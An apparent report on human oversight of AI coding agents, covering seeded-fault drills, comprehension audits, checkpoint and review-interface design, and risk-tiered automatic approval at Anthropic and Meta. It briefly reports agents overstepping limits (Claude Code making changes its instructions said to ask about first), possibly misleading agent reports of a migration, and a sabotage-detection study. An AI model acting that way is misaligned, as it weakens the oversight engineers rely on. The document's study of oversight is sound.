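A team that merges 400 PRs a month and plants a fault in one of every 50 will have its first 20 results after about ten weeks, but will need more than two years to reach 200. By then its agents will have changed, and probably some of its people too. Several teams could pool their results, or one team could settle for a rough figure, which would still distinguish a catch rate of 10% from one of 60%.

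There is also a way to estimate missed faults without planting any. Two people review the same change separately, and the team counts how many faults they both found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about checking computer-verified mathematics, describes the history of this method in software inspection and gives the formula:

estimated total = (first reviewer's faults + 1) × (second reviewer's faults + 1) ÷ (faults both found + 1) − 1

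If one reviewer finds eight faults, the other finds seven, and five are the same, the estimated total is 9 × 8 ÷ 6 − 1 = 11. Together they found ten, so about one remains. But the method relies on the reviewers missing faults independently of each other. If neither thinks about slow replies from the payment provider, the estimate won't include the double refund. Seeded faults avoid this problem because the team knows they are there.

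### Getting the fault out again

An X-ray screener who misses a false weapon does no harm, because the bag contained no weapon. But a fault planted in a PR is real code. A reviewer who misses it will approve it, and unless someone then removes it, it will end up in the company's product.

One solution is to keep a hidden record of planted faults and have software block the merge of any PR that contains one. After the reviewer has decided, the software restores the original code, reruns the tests and only then allows the merge. The block must work whatever the reviewer does, since the faults are planted to measure how often reviewers miss them.

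It is safer to plant faults in copies of old PRs that can't be merged into the shared code, but reviewers then spend time on changes the company won't use. At 15 minutes each, 200 such reviews take 50 hours and cost $5,000 at $100 an hour. Some reviewers may also recognize the old code and realize they are being tested.

This training would be much easier to do with permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving a dangerous command didn't run it. A coding tool could occasionally show such prompts during everyday work and immediately tell engineers whether they had caught the danger, much as an airport can when it shows screeners fake weapons. No company appears to have said that its tool does this.

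### Realism and trust

The catch rate for seeded faults is misleadingly high if they are easier to find than real ones, and people are not very good at making them realistic. According to the 2010 paper on spreadsheet errors, people who plant errors overlook some kinds that occur naturally. In practice, seeding has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain but failed for difficult ones. If reviewers catch 45% of planted faults but only 20% of real ones, and they find 18 real faults, dividing 18 by 45% gives an estimated total of 40, when the true number is about 90.

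The best remedy may be to reuse real faults. For two experiments on inspecting requirements documents, researchers put back 15 to 29 defects per document that the original writers had made or that had come to light later in development. A software team can do the same with faults from its reverted changes and past incidents. This leaves out faults that nobody has found, which are presumably the hardest to find.

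Reviewers who suspect a test also behave differently, so Pistillo and colleagues think tests with planted faults probably overstate how much people catch in real work. That suspicion may still be useful for training, if people who think any change could contain a planted fault read every change more carefully.

That suspicion damages trust. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux banned contributions from the University of Minnesota after researchers there had sent them deliberately flawed changes, without their consent, to see whether reviewers would accept them. Developers can also lose trust in the agent. In one experiment, described in RDEL's newsletter article *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, they did so after learning that their agent had delivered a planted fault. Some loss of trust would be healthy in people who had trusted the agent too much, but it makes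 little sense to trust an agent less because a colleague tampered with its work.

A team can avoid the worst of this by announcing the programme but not the individual faults, telling reviewers afterwards which faults were planted, and keeping the results out of performance reviews. Employers already run one kind of drill in roughly this way, and it has been properly tested.

### A warning from phishing drills

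Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to get people to click on a harmful link. Anyone who clicks sees a page of training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. UC San Diego calls it the largest study of such training to date (*Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*).

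The 2023 trial randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for its full eight months and sent them one fake email a month. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Those who clicked in the other groups saw one of four kinds of training, either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email that had just fooled them.

Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. The employer's separate annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it a year before.

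One reason is that people didn't finish most of the training. They completed only 24% of the sessions, and they closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the group. This was probably because they had other work to do, not because they had grown tired of the training, since they were no less likely to complete a repeat session than their first.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who saw one but did not finish. This may be because more conscientious people were more likely to finish, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since people who finished the reading version did no better afterwards. Their odds of clicking rose with each additional page they completed, although people could only complete several pages by being fooled several times.

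Much of this applies to seeded faults. Earlier studies of phishing training had looked promising, but mostly with volunteers in laboratories who spent several minutes on the material. The improvement after feedback in the experiment with silent defects is also a laboratory result, and it could shrink in the same way once engineers have a queue of PRs to clear. The difference between the emails matters here too, because a team that plants easier faults in its second quarter will see its catch rate rise even if nobody has learned anything. To find out whether the exercise works, the team would need to choose the faults at random from the same collection and keep a control group.

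There is some reason to expect this kind of training to work better in code review. Phishing drills teach only the people who click, while a reviewer can get feedback on every seeded fault, whether they caught it or not. Finding bad code is also a reviewer's main task, whereas spotting bad emails distracts nurses from their work. Permission prompts are more like the emails, because they interrupt people who are trying to do something else.

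### Comprehension audits

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for, whereas seeded faults test whether they notice errors. The proposal is for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, where agents now write most of the code. Nobody has tried it yet, even as a pilot.

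Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a major change to a system, and call in the people who directed it and accepted the results. The meeting would resemble a doctoral oral exam and might last 90 minutes. The auditors would give short notice so nobody could cram. Participants could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

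They would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves (including when it fails), and the process that led to it. They would need only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. They would not have to explain the internal causes of an AI model's behavior, because the field as a whole doesn't know them. The standard applies to the group, so each question needs only one member who can answer it.

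The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause releases that depend on the work until the people responsible show that they understand it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release software and has to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals face no discipline, and the company can appeal.

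A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work were below standard, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% were below standard, the chance would fall to 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. The auditors would therefore also look for warning signs, such as a sudden drop in review comments, when choosing what to examine.

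Indirect evidence for the idea comes from a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Engineers who expect to explain their work to an auditor might likewise read it more carefully. But a team can understand its code well and still not have thought of slow replies, so passing the audit would not mean the code was correct. Auditors may also struggle to distinguish what engineers understood when they approved the work from what they have learned since.

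Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or more than 50 hours per audit. An ordinary software team could not spare that much time, but it could run a small version, in which a colleague picks one merged PR a week and spends 15 minutes asking the engineer who requested it how it works. For the refund feature, a good question would be "What happens if the provider doesn't respond?"

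To show that human attention is declining, Bodkin and colleagues also examined PRs from 224 organizations with open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. In the later period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of PRs with no trace of AI use, the same as in 2024. The rate for PRs with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally.

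The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit PRs in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' PRs in 2024, but the share later fell below 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, it fell only to about 40%.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had dropped to 36% of its 2024 level for PRs with traces of AI use and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but it may have more to do with volume. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments across 2.8 times as many lines, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. This rough comparison suggests that reviewers were doing as much reviewing as before but couldn't keep up with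 the extra code.

### How well the case for transfer holds up

The best argument for training reviewers the way airlines train pilots is that reviewers should be far easier to train. They don't need a simulator, because they can pause whenever they like and reread an old pull request as often as they want. Engineers can't pause during an outage or while an agent is deleting data, so drills make more sense for those situations than reading exercises.

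Practice is also cheap. Half an hour a month at $100 an hour costs $600 a year per engineer. Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 changes a year, 20 of them faulty, and each missed fault costs $2,000. Practice then pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by 1.5 percentage points. An improvement of 1.7 points, the same size as the effect of the phishing training, would save only $680 a year, but it would save $6,800 if each missed fault cost $20,000. The low price is therefore a good reason to try practice on payment code, where missed faults can be expensive, but not to require it of every engineer.

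Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Airlines train their pilots because regulators require it, and pilots can't fly passengers without a licence. Engineers need no licence to approve a change to a billing system, so a company can drop the exercises when a deadline approaches. A target for merged PRs, like the one at the company that doubled its output, would add to the pressure to drop them.

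Software teams also lack a common simulator. Boeing 777 pilots can practise in the same simulated cockpit, but two companies' billing systems may have almost nothing in common. Exercises on shared code could teach engineers to consider repeated requests, but not that their own service repeats them. Exercises based on the team's own history are better, though a young company has little history to use and long-serving engineers will remember the answers.

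The hardest problem is that agents change quickly. An airliner can fail in much the same ways for decades, but a company may replace its coding agent's model several times a year, and each model makes different mistakes. Practice on the faults of 2025 may therefore prepare a team for errors that agents no longer make. Some faults should last longer because they come from what people leave out of their requests. If nobody specifies what should happen when a refund is delayed, a new model will lack that information too. Exercises about missing requirements should therefore stay useful longer than exercises about one model's habits. Even these will need regular additions, since the experiments with added search targets suggest that practice on one kind of target helps mostly with that kind.

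## Checkpoints and interfaces that call for judgement

Engineers may do a training exercise once a month, but they use their coding tools every day. Their designers decide when the agent stops for a person, what that person sees, and what that person must do before the agent continues. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly on tasks other than code review.

### Before the agent starts

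Plan approval lets an engineer correct a mistake before the agent writes the code. Adding partial refunds to the refund plan takes a minute, but adding them after the agent has finished means rereading and retesting much of the code. Engineers do use this opportunity, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them. But they may accept a wrong plan that reads well, for the same reasons they accept plausible code.

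*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a well-chosen question makes people examine a plan more critically. In the experiment, 214 people from many occupations received five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered a question about the plan, then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

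One group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often and those who answered the "what if" question most often, which was the only reliable difference between groups. Neither group differed clearly from the people who clicked "Proceed", and asking both questions worked no better than asking one. The questions did not noticeably increase the effort people reported. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback to choose between the two would have picked the less effective one.

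A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found instead that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the control group. But this analysis also contradicts the raw scores by showing that people did better on faulty plans than on sound ones. A label reversed by mistake would explain both contradictions, although Ghosh and colleagues don't mention one. The experiment therefore justifies trying the assumptions question, but not relying on it.

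The ranking may also differ for code. For the refund feature, asking "What if the payment provider doesn't reply?" leads the engineer directly to the double refund, while a question about assumptions helps only if the engineer notices that the plan assumes the provider will reply quickly.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had found that approving a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it. Acceptance criteria help because they describe the result instead of the steps, stating before the work starts what must be true when it is finished. One for the refund feature might be "Each refund reaches the customer once, even if the provider replies late."

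Without such statements, a reviewer has to guess what the code is meant to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers. Each of five short Python functions contained one planted fault, and Claude reviewed each function five times with no specification. Its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the functions, depending on how much specialist knowledge the correct behaviour required. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, Claude objected to something else in that function and declared it correct. A human colleague who doesn't know the intended behaviour may do no better, though the experiment didn't test people.

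Engineers should probably write the important acceptance criteria themselves, even though an agent can draft them in seconds. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers recognized only about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions, which are much like acceptance criteria. Copying criteria from elsewhere may not help understanding either. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, Balepur and colleagues found that students who pasted the assignment's criteria into their requests to the agent understood their code least. Those who included pieces of code understood it best, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. The students chose how to write their requests, so this evidence is only suggestive.

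### Pauses while the agent works

Permission prompts interrupt an engineer to approve individual commands, many of which mean little on their own. Milestone pauses come when the agent has finished something a person can judge, such as a plan, a working function or a trial run.

Experienced developers seem to prefer checkpoints at milestones. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry was subtle bugs getting through review (13 participants), followed by losing their own understanding of the code (12). *Hedwig* also cites an experiment with 48 people, 81% of whom preferred intermediate checkpoints to confirming everything at the end. These preferences don't show that people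 catch more faults at milestones.

Engineers are more likely to pay real attention when an agent pauses for approval if it does so rarely. Isolated environments reduce the need for pauses by making most commands harmless. The agent works on a copy of the project, with made-up customer data and no passwords for the live systems, so it can install libraries or empty tables without asking. Isolation also limits side effects that code review would miss, which *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes as a risk of poorly isolated tools.

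Making actions easy to undo further reduces the number of decisions engineers have to make, and some developers already name reversibility as a condition for giving agents more autonomy. If the tool saves the state of the project before each step, an engineer can inspect the result and go back, instead of predicting what a command will do. Suppose an agent runs 60 commands for the refund feature. If 55 affect only the isolated copy and three others are easy to reverse, a person has to decide on only two. These might be a change to the live database and a refund sent to a real card, which restoring the project would not reverse.

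### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to ask

Deciding when a coding agent should pause takes work, and the answer can change as a developer gets to know the agent. Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a command-line coding agent, to learn from each developer's decisions when it should pause.

A developer begins by writing rules in plain English. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or as guidance and shows the developer the result for confirmation. "Never write to files under config/prod/" becomes a hard constraint, which ordinary software enforces regardless of the AI model's output. A preference such as reusing existing code becomes guidance, which Hedwig adds to the model's instructions when it is relevant to the task.

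When the model proposes an action, such as editing a file, Hedwig checks it against the hard constraints. It then gives the action a score between 0 and 1 based on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it concerns security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The method is logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

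score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *z* is a weighted sum of the features. In the researchers' demonstration, Hedwig silently approved actions that scored above 0.90. It approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for the developer to inspect afterwards, and it stopped to ask about anything below 0.20. Hedwig adjusts the weights after each decision, so three refusals on one file make it more likely to ask about such changes, and five approvals on another make it less likely to ask there.

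The model can also stop on its own when it is unsure. In the demonstration, before editing anything, it asked the developer which of two designs to use. It saved the answer and didn't raise the question again in a related task. A summary at the end of each session separates the pauses the model chose from those the rules and scores required. Developers can also withdraw trust from one type of change without resetting everything else.

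Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real users. They trained it on 20 made-up decisions from each and had it carry out two small tasks with 11 edits in total. For comparison, they gave Claude Code the same preferences in an instruction file. Another AI model judged which edits called for a pause.

| Simulated developer | Tool | Necessary pauses made | Unnecessary pauses |
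|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written preferences | None needed | 0 |

Claude Code made two changes that its instructions told it to ask about first. This is a good reason to enforce important limits in separate software rather than rely on the model to follow them. Otherwise, the comparison provides little evidence because each version ran only once, and Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative.

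Hedwig learns mainly from approvals, so a developer who approves 50 prompts without reading them trains it to stop asking. Better testing wouldn't remove this weakness in the design. Hedwig also records how carefully people seem to review, but visible effort was a poor predictor of success in the experiment with silent defects.

The middle band of scores is also worrying, because Hedwig carries out these actions and mentions them afterwards. Hedwig trains on approvals and refusals, so a score of 0.25 means roughly that the developer would approve the action one time in four. Going ahead at those odds may be acceptable for an edit that anyone can reverse, but not for a deletion. Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action is reversible, and the researchers warn that it may behave differently on riskier work such as data migrations.

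### What the reviewer sees

Once the agent has finished, the order of the files can affect what a reviewer finds. GitHub and similar tools list them alphabetically. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files, two of which each contained a planted fault. The researchers put one of these two files first and the other last, and swapped them for about half of the participants.

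One fault denied a 10% discount to customers at membership level 2. Participants found it in 34 of 56 cases (61%) when its file came first but in only 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The researchers report this as 64% lower odds, but the detection rate fell by about two fifths. The other fault doubled the shipping cost for customers in the UK. Participants found it in 52% of cases when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

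Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters of them thought the file's position had not affected whether they found each fault, so reviewers are unlikely to correct for it unprompted.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in 330,343 real PRs. Later bug fixes touched 56.7% of the files listed first and 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a later fix doesn't show that the PR caused the bug, and alphabetical order tends to put different kinds of file in different positions. Still, putting the riskiest file first, or having the PR's author say where to start, takes almost no effort.

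Reviewers might also read the tests first. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which people who did this found more faults in the tests than people who read the tests last, and as many faults in the main code. Finding more faults in the tests is useful when an agent has written both the tests and the code.

Smaller changes should be easier to review, and attention does thin out as a PR grows. In *Does Order Matter?*, each additional file cut the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. Over ten additional files, the odds fall by 60%:

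1 − 0.913¹⁰ = 0.60

But the smallest PRs did not have the best record. Later bug fixes touched more than 60% of the files in PRs with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and more than 59% in those with over 20. Rahman, Codabux and Roy suggest that tiny PRs give reviewers too little context. Many tiny PRs may also be quick repairs to code that already had problems. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target. It makes more sense to divide an agent's work into pieces that can each be understood alone. Reviewers already expect this. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues found that 51% of practitioners put off reviewing a very large AI-written PR if it wasn't clearly divided, and 65% did so if the description was vague.

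A reviewer learns very little from a green tick beside the tests. Many tools can also show coverage, which marks the lines that ran during the tests. If the agent's change includes the code that resends a refund request, coverage would show that no test had run it. But if that code was already elsewhere in the billing service, coverage could mark every new line as tested and the double refund would remain.

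A list of situations would be more useful, with "ordinary refund" and "nonexistent payment" marked as tested and "late reply" marked as untested. An agent could draft the list, but it might leave out any situation it overlooked when writing the code. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) suggests showing reviewers the task description that the agent received. Reviewers could then build part of the list from that description.

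Some reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* ask for a test that fails before the change and passes after it. The initial failure at least shows that the test can detect the problem it was written for.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means making a person reason about a decision before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and a deliberate pause to reconsider a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on people getting advice from an AI.

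Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three forcing designs performed about equally well.

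| Help available | Found the right ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| AI suggestion with forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers and cut the share of people who followed the AI from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI still did much better on those questions.

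Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing had a cost when the AI was right. The table's figures imply that people then found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion at once, and 67% with forcing:

(56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72

(57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67

The five-point difference could be chance. If it is real, it matters a lot for an agent that is wrong in only 2% of its changes. Gaining 19 points on those changes adds about 0.4 points to overall accuracy, while losing five points on the other 98% subtracts 4.9. Forcing would then be worthwhile only where a missed fault does far more harm than a needless objection, as with payments or deletions.

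Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the people who clearly benefited from forcing when the AI was wrong were those who enjoy demanding thought. Forcing could therefore help a team's most careful reviewers more than the reviewers the team worries about.

Neither this experiment nor the one on plans involved code, and no trial seems to have tested cognitive forcing on professional reviewers of agents' work. The nearest evidence, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, is research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues on beginners. Those who had to explain their reasoning before they received AI-written code stayed more engaged and did less passive copying. Ghosh and colleagues also say that withholding part of the AI's explanation, so that people must work it out, has reduced overreliance in other tasks.

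*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes forms of cognitive forcing for code review. A reviewer might have to name the failure they expect before seeing the test results, or give a reason based on evidence before accepting a high-risk change. A checklist can have a similar effect if its questions are specific. In the experiment with silent defects, most failures came from checks that were too general, so "What happens if this request is sent twice?" will probably help more than "Is the error handling correct?" *Does Order Matter?* recommends a short checklist for each file so that reviewers don't skip any files, but does not test one.

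Programmers have already built a stricter version that uses quizzes. *PR Quiz*, by the programmer dkamm, uses AI to write questions about a pull request. According to the launch post, *A GitHub Action that quizzes you on a pull request*, the tool blocks the merge until someone passes, and teams can limit the number of attempts and exempt small changes. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers* describes a similar tool with multiple-choice questions. Apparently, no trial has shown that either tool improves understanding or catches more faults.

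A quiz could reveal that nobody has read the code. But questions drawn from the diff tend to cover what the code does, so they may miss the double refund, which comes from a case the code doesn't handle. The reviewer could also have another AI answer the questions.

*Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an optional "Learning" style in Claude Code that leaves small but important parts of the code for the developer to write. This resembles a pilot's brief return to manual control, and an engineer could use it for the few lines that decide whether to resend a refund. The style's effect on later review is unknown.

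### A database migration from plan to deletion

A migration changes the structure of a database and often moves the data already in it. Suppose the billing service has always recorded refunds in its payments table, and the engineer asks an agent to move them to the new refunds table and delete the old column.

The database marks 50,000 payments as refunded. The old column contains an amount for 46,000 of them. The other 4,000 date from the company's early years, when every refund was for the full payment and the service left the amount blank. The agent writes code that copies only the payments with an amount. The code runs without errors and passes its tests, but the new table is missing those 4,000 refunds. Support staff could refund those customers a second time.

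No team has tested the following sequence as a whole. It applies the designs above to this one change.

| When | Question for the engineer | Evidence on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | What does "copy every refund" assume about old records? | Number of payments marked refunded, with and without an amount |
| Before work starts | What must still be true afterwards? | Current number of refunded payments and total refunded, for the engineer to use in the criteria |
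| After a trial run on a copy | How many refunds should the new table contain? | The actual number, shown only after the engineer answers |
| Pull request | Which kinds of old record did no test include? | The migration file first, then the kinds of record in the live data beside the tests that cover them |
| Before deleting the old column | How would the team restore it? | Result and duration of a practice restore from backup |

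At the trial run, an engineer who has read the criteria will predict 50,000 refunds and see 46,000. They then have to explain the missing 4,000 before the agent continues. The numbers should come directly from the database, because the agent might report that it "copied all 46,000 refunds", which is true of the amounts it looked for but gives no hint of a problem.

The engineer can make the migration safer still by splitting it into two PRs. The first copies the refunds and leaves the old column alone, and the second deletes the column a month later. If everyone misses the blank amounts at first, the engineer can copy the original records again. Only the deletion is hard to reverse, so it should require a pause that nobody can switch off, regardless of who must approve it under the company's rules. The trial run needs no permission prompts because it happens on a disposable copy.

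### When a question becomes another habit

Typing "looks fine" can become as automatic for an engineer as clicking "approve". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function may raise the average in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to enter meaningless text. The existing experiments can't rule this out because participants spent about 15 minutes on the meals and about an hour on the writing tasks, far less time than an engineer has to get used to a question at work.

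The objection is probably right about any question that appears on every change and accepts any answer. It is less convincing for a question like the one about the trial run, because the right number differs each time, software can compare the answer with the result, and a wrong prediction gives the engineer something to investigate. In the earlier research on warnings, the designs that stayed effective when repeated also made people interact with the part that had changed. An engineer could still copy the number from the agent's plan, so the tool would have to ask for it before the agent states it.

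The total number of interruptions also matters. A team that adds five questions to 50 permission prompts a day gives its engineers 55 things to click through. If isolation makes 48 of the prompts unnecessary, the total falls to seven. More time for each decision would also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that adding a forced question while keeping an impossible deadline could leave less time to think about the most serious cases.

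A team can find out whether reviewers now answer a question out of habit by showing it on a random half of its high-risk changes, seeding faults in both halves, and comparing the two halves' catch rates in the first month and again in the sixth. A small team would get only a rough answer, just as 20 seeded faults give only a rough catch rate. If the question no longer makes a visible difference by the sixth month, the team should replace it or drop it, because answering it still takes time.

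## Deciding which changes a person must read

A team that merges hundreds of agent-written changes a month can't question each one carefully and do a practice restore for it. The team has to decide which changes a person will read at all, and engineers disagree about which ones those should be.

Many people want a person to read every change, and most teams still try to. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers rejected AI that merges code or takes final responsibility for it. But it also cites research in which developers wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on review, which is less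 than three hours of a 40-hour week. At 400 lines an hour, they could review about 1,100 lines in that time.

Others, including Anthropic's Claude Code team and Meta, sort changes into risk tiers that determine how many people, if any, must approve each change.

A third group thinks people should stop reading most code and check what the software does instead. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) makes the fullest case for this. Some teams already work this way. In Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes a client's team that now needs only an AI tool's approval to merge a change. The developer was a little sad about this because reviewing had been a good way to learn unfamiliar parts of the system.

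### How the Claude Code team checks a change

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. The team wants most PRs to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without an increase in reverts or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

| Layer | What happens | What can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the PR | Claude runs the tests and the build; a second agent reads the diff in a fresh session | Problems that Claude or the author finds |
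| Required automatic checks | Software runs tests on several platforms and packages the program | Any failure |
| AI code review | Several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and the findings that survive are ranked by severity | An unresolved finding |
| Security review | Claude makes a separate pass for security problems | An unresolved finding |
| Human approval | A classifier asks for no approver, one or two | An approver's objection |
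| Merge queue | The checks run again on the latest shared code with the change added | Any failure |
| Release | Anthropic's staff use the new version first, then customers receive it in stages | The author or on-call engineer, who can switch a feature off or revert the change |

Some parts of the code always need a human reviewer, whatever the classifier outputs. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the process, these include billing, the program that updates Claude Code, and the files that control the automatic checks. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Because the refund feature is part of billing, a person would have to read it.

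The AI reviewer has itself needed supervision. One PR went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, so the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. The team also turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions or model only if its score on these tests improves. This is a sensible use of real faults, although the tests can't include faults that nobody has noticed.

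InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This is close to the comprehension debt that Osmani, one of Wang's two co-authors, warned about. Even before agents, large teams rarely had anyone who understood everything. It matters more whether somebody understands each important part.

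### What the figures from June to September leave open

Between June and September 2026, the number of PRs the team merged more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team reverted 2% of 1,000 PRs in June and 1.2% of 2,000 in September, reverts would have risen from 20 to 24.

The fall in the share is still a good result, but a before-and-after comparison can't show what caused it. No similar team kept its old process, so the figures can't separate the effect of the risk tiers from that of the AI reviewer, the extra tests or better code. The team's AI models may also have improved during those months, and the revert rate would have fallen too if agents had made it easier to split work into small, simple PRs.

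The revert rate also has the same gaps here as at the company that doubled its output. In addition, this team can switch off a faulty feature without reverting anything, and PRs from late September had only a few weeks to cause problems before Wang's account appeared on October 15.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these figures. It repeats them in *Introducing Claude Ship* (November 2026), which announces a product that reviews and fixes PRs, and approves routine ones if the customer's written policy allows it. Eight months earlier, the company's AI reviewer could not approve PRs. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call".

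The figures do show that one team greatly increased its output without a sudden rise in reverts, while machines did most of the reading. The company that set out to double its output saw similar results.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a much larger system of this kind. In one year, changes merged by people grew by 105.9% in lines of code, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month. If both figures describe the same work, the amount of code per developer grew about threefold:

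2.059 × 1.51 = 3.1

Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Meta's system, RADAR, puts each change through a series of filters and sends any change that fails one to a person. The filters depend on where the change came from. Many changes come from an agent doing a standard task, such as removing unused code, and these pass only if the task has caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and few reverts. RADAR also excludes some code completely, including code that falls under US financial reporting law.

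A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. A change from an agent task with a strong record qualifies if it is among the safest 50%, and other AI-written changes qualify if they are among the safest 20%. Changes by human authors normally have to be among the safest 5%. The threshold is loosest for agent tasks with a strong record because a task that an agent has done 1,000 times is more predictable than an engineer's new idea.

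Finally, an AI reviewer reads the code. To approve it, the reviewer must classify every part as a safe kind of change, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes from agents then go through a delay during which a person can still object.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. These comparisons are weak evidence about whether automatic approval is as safe as human review, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to go wrong. Those changes might have done as well or better with a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not comparable.

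A footnote provides more relevant evidence. Experts at Meta examined all of the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is slightly unclear. This suggests that human review would have added little on these changes, but it relies on the company's own judgement in hindsight.

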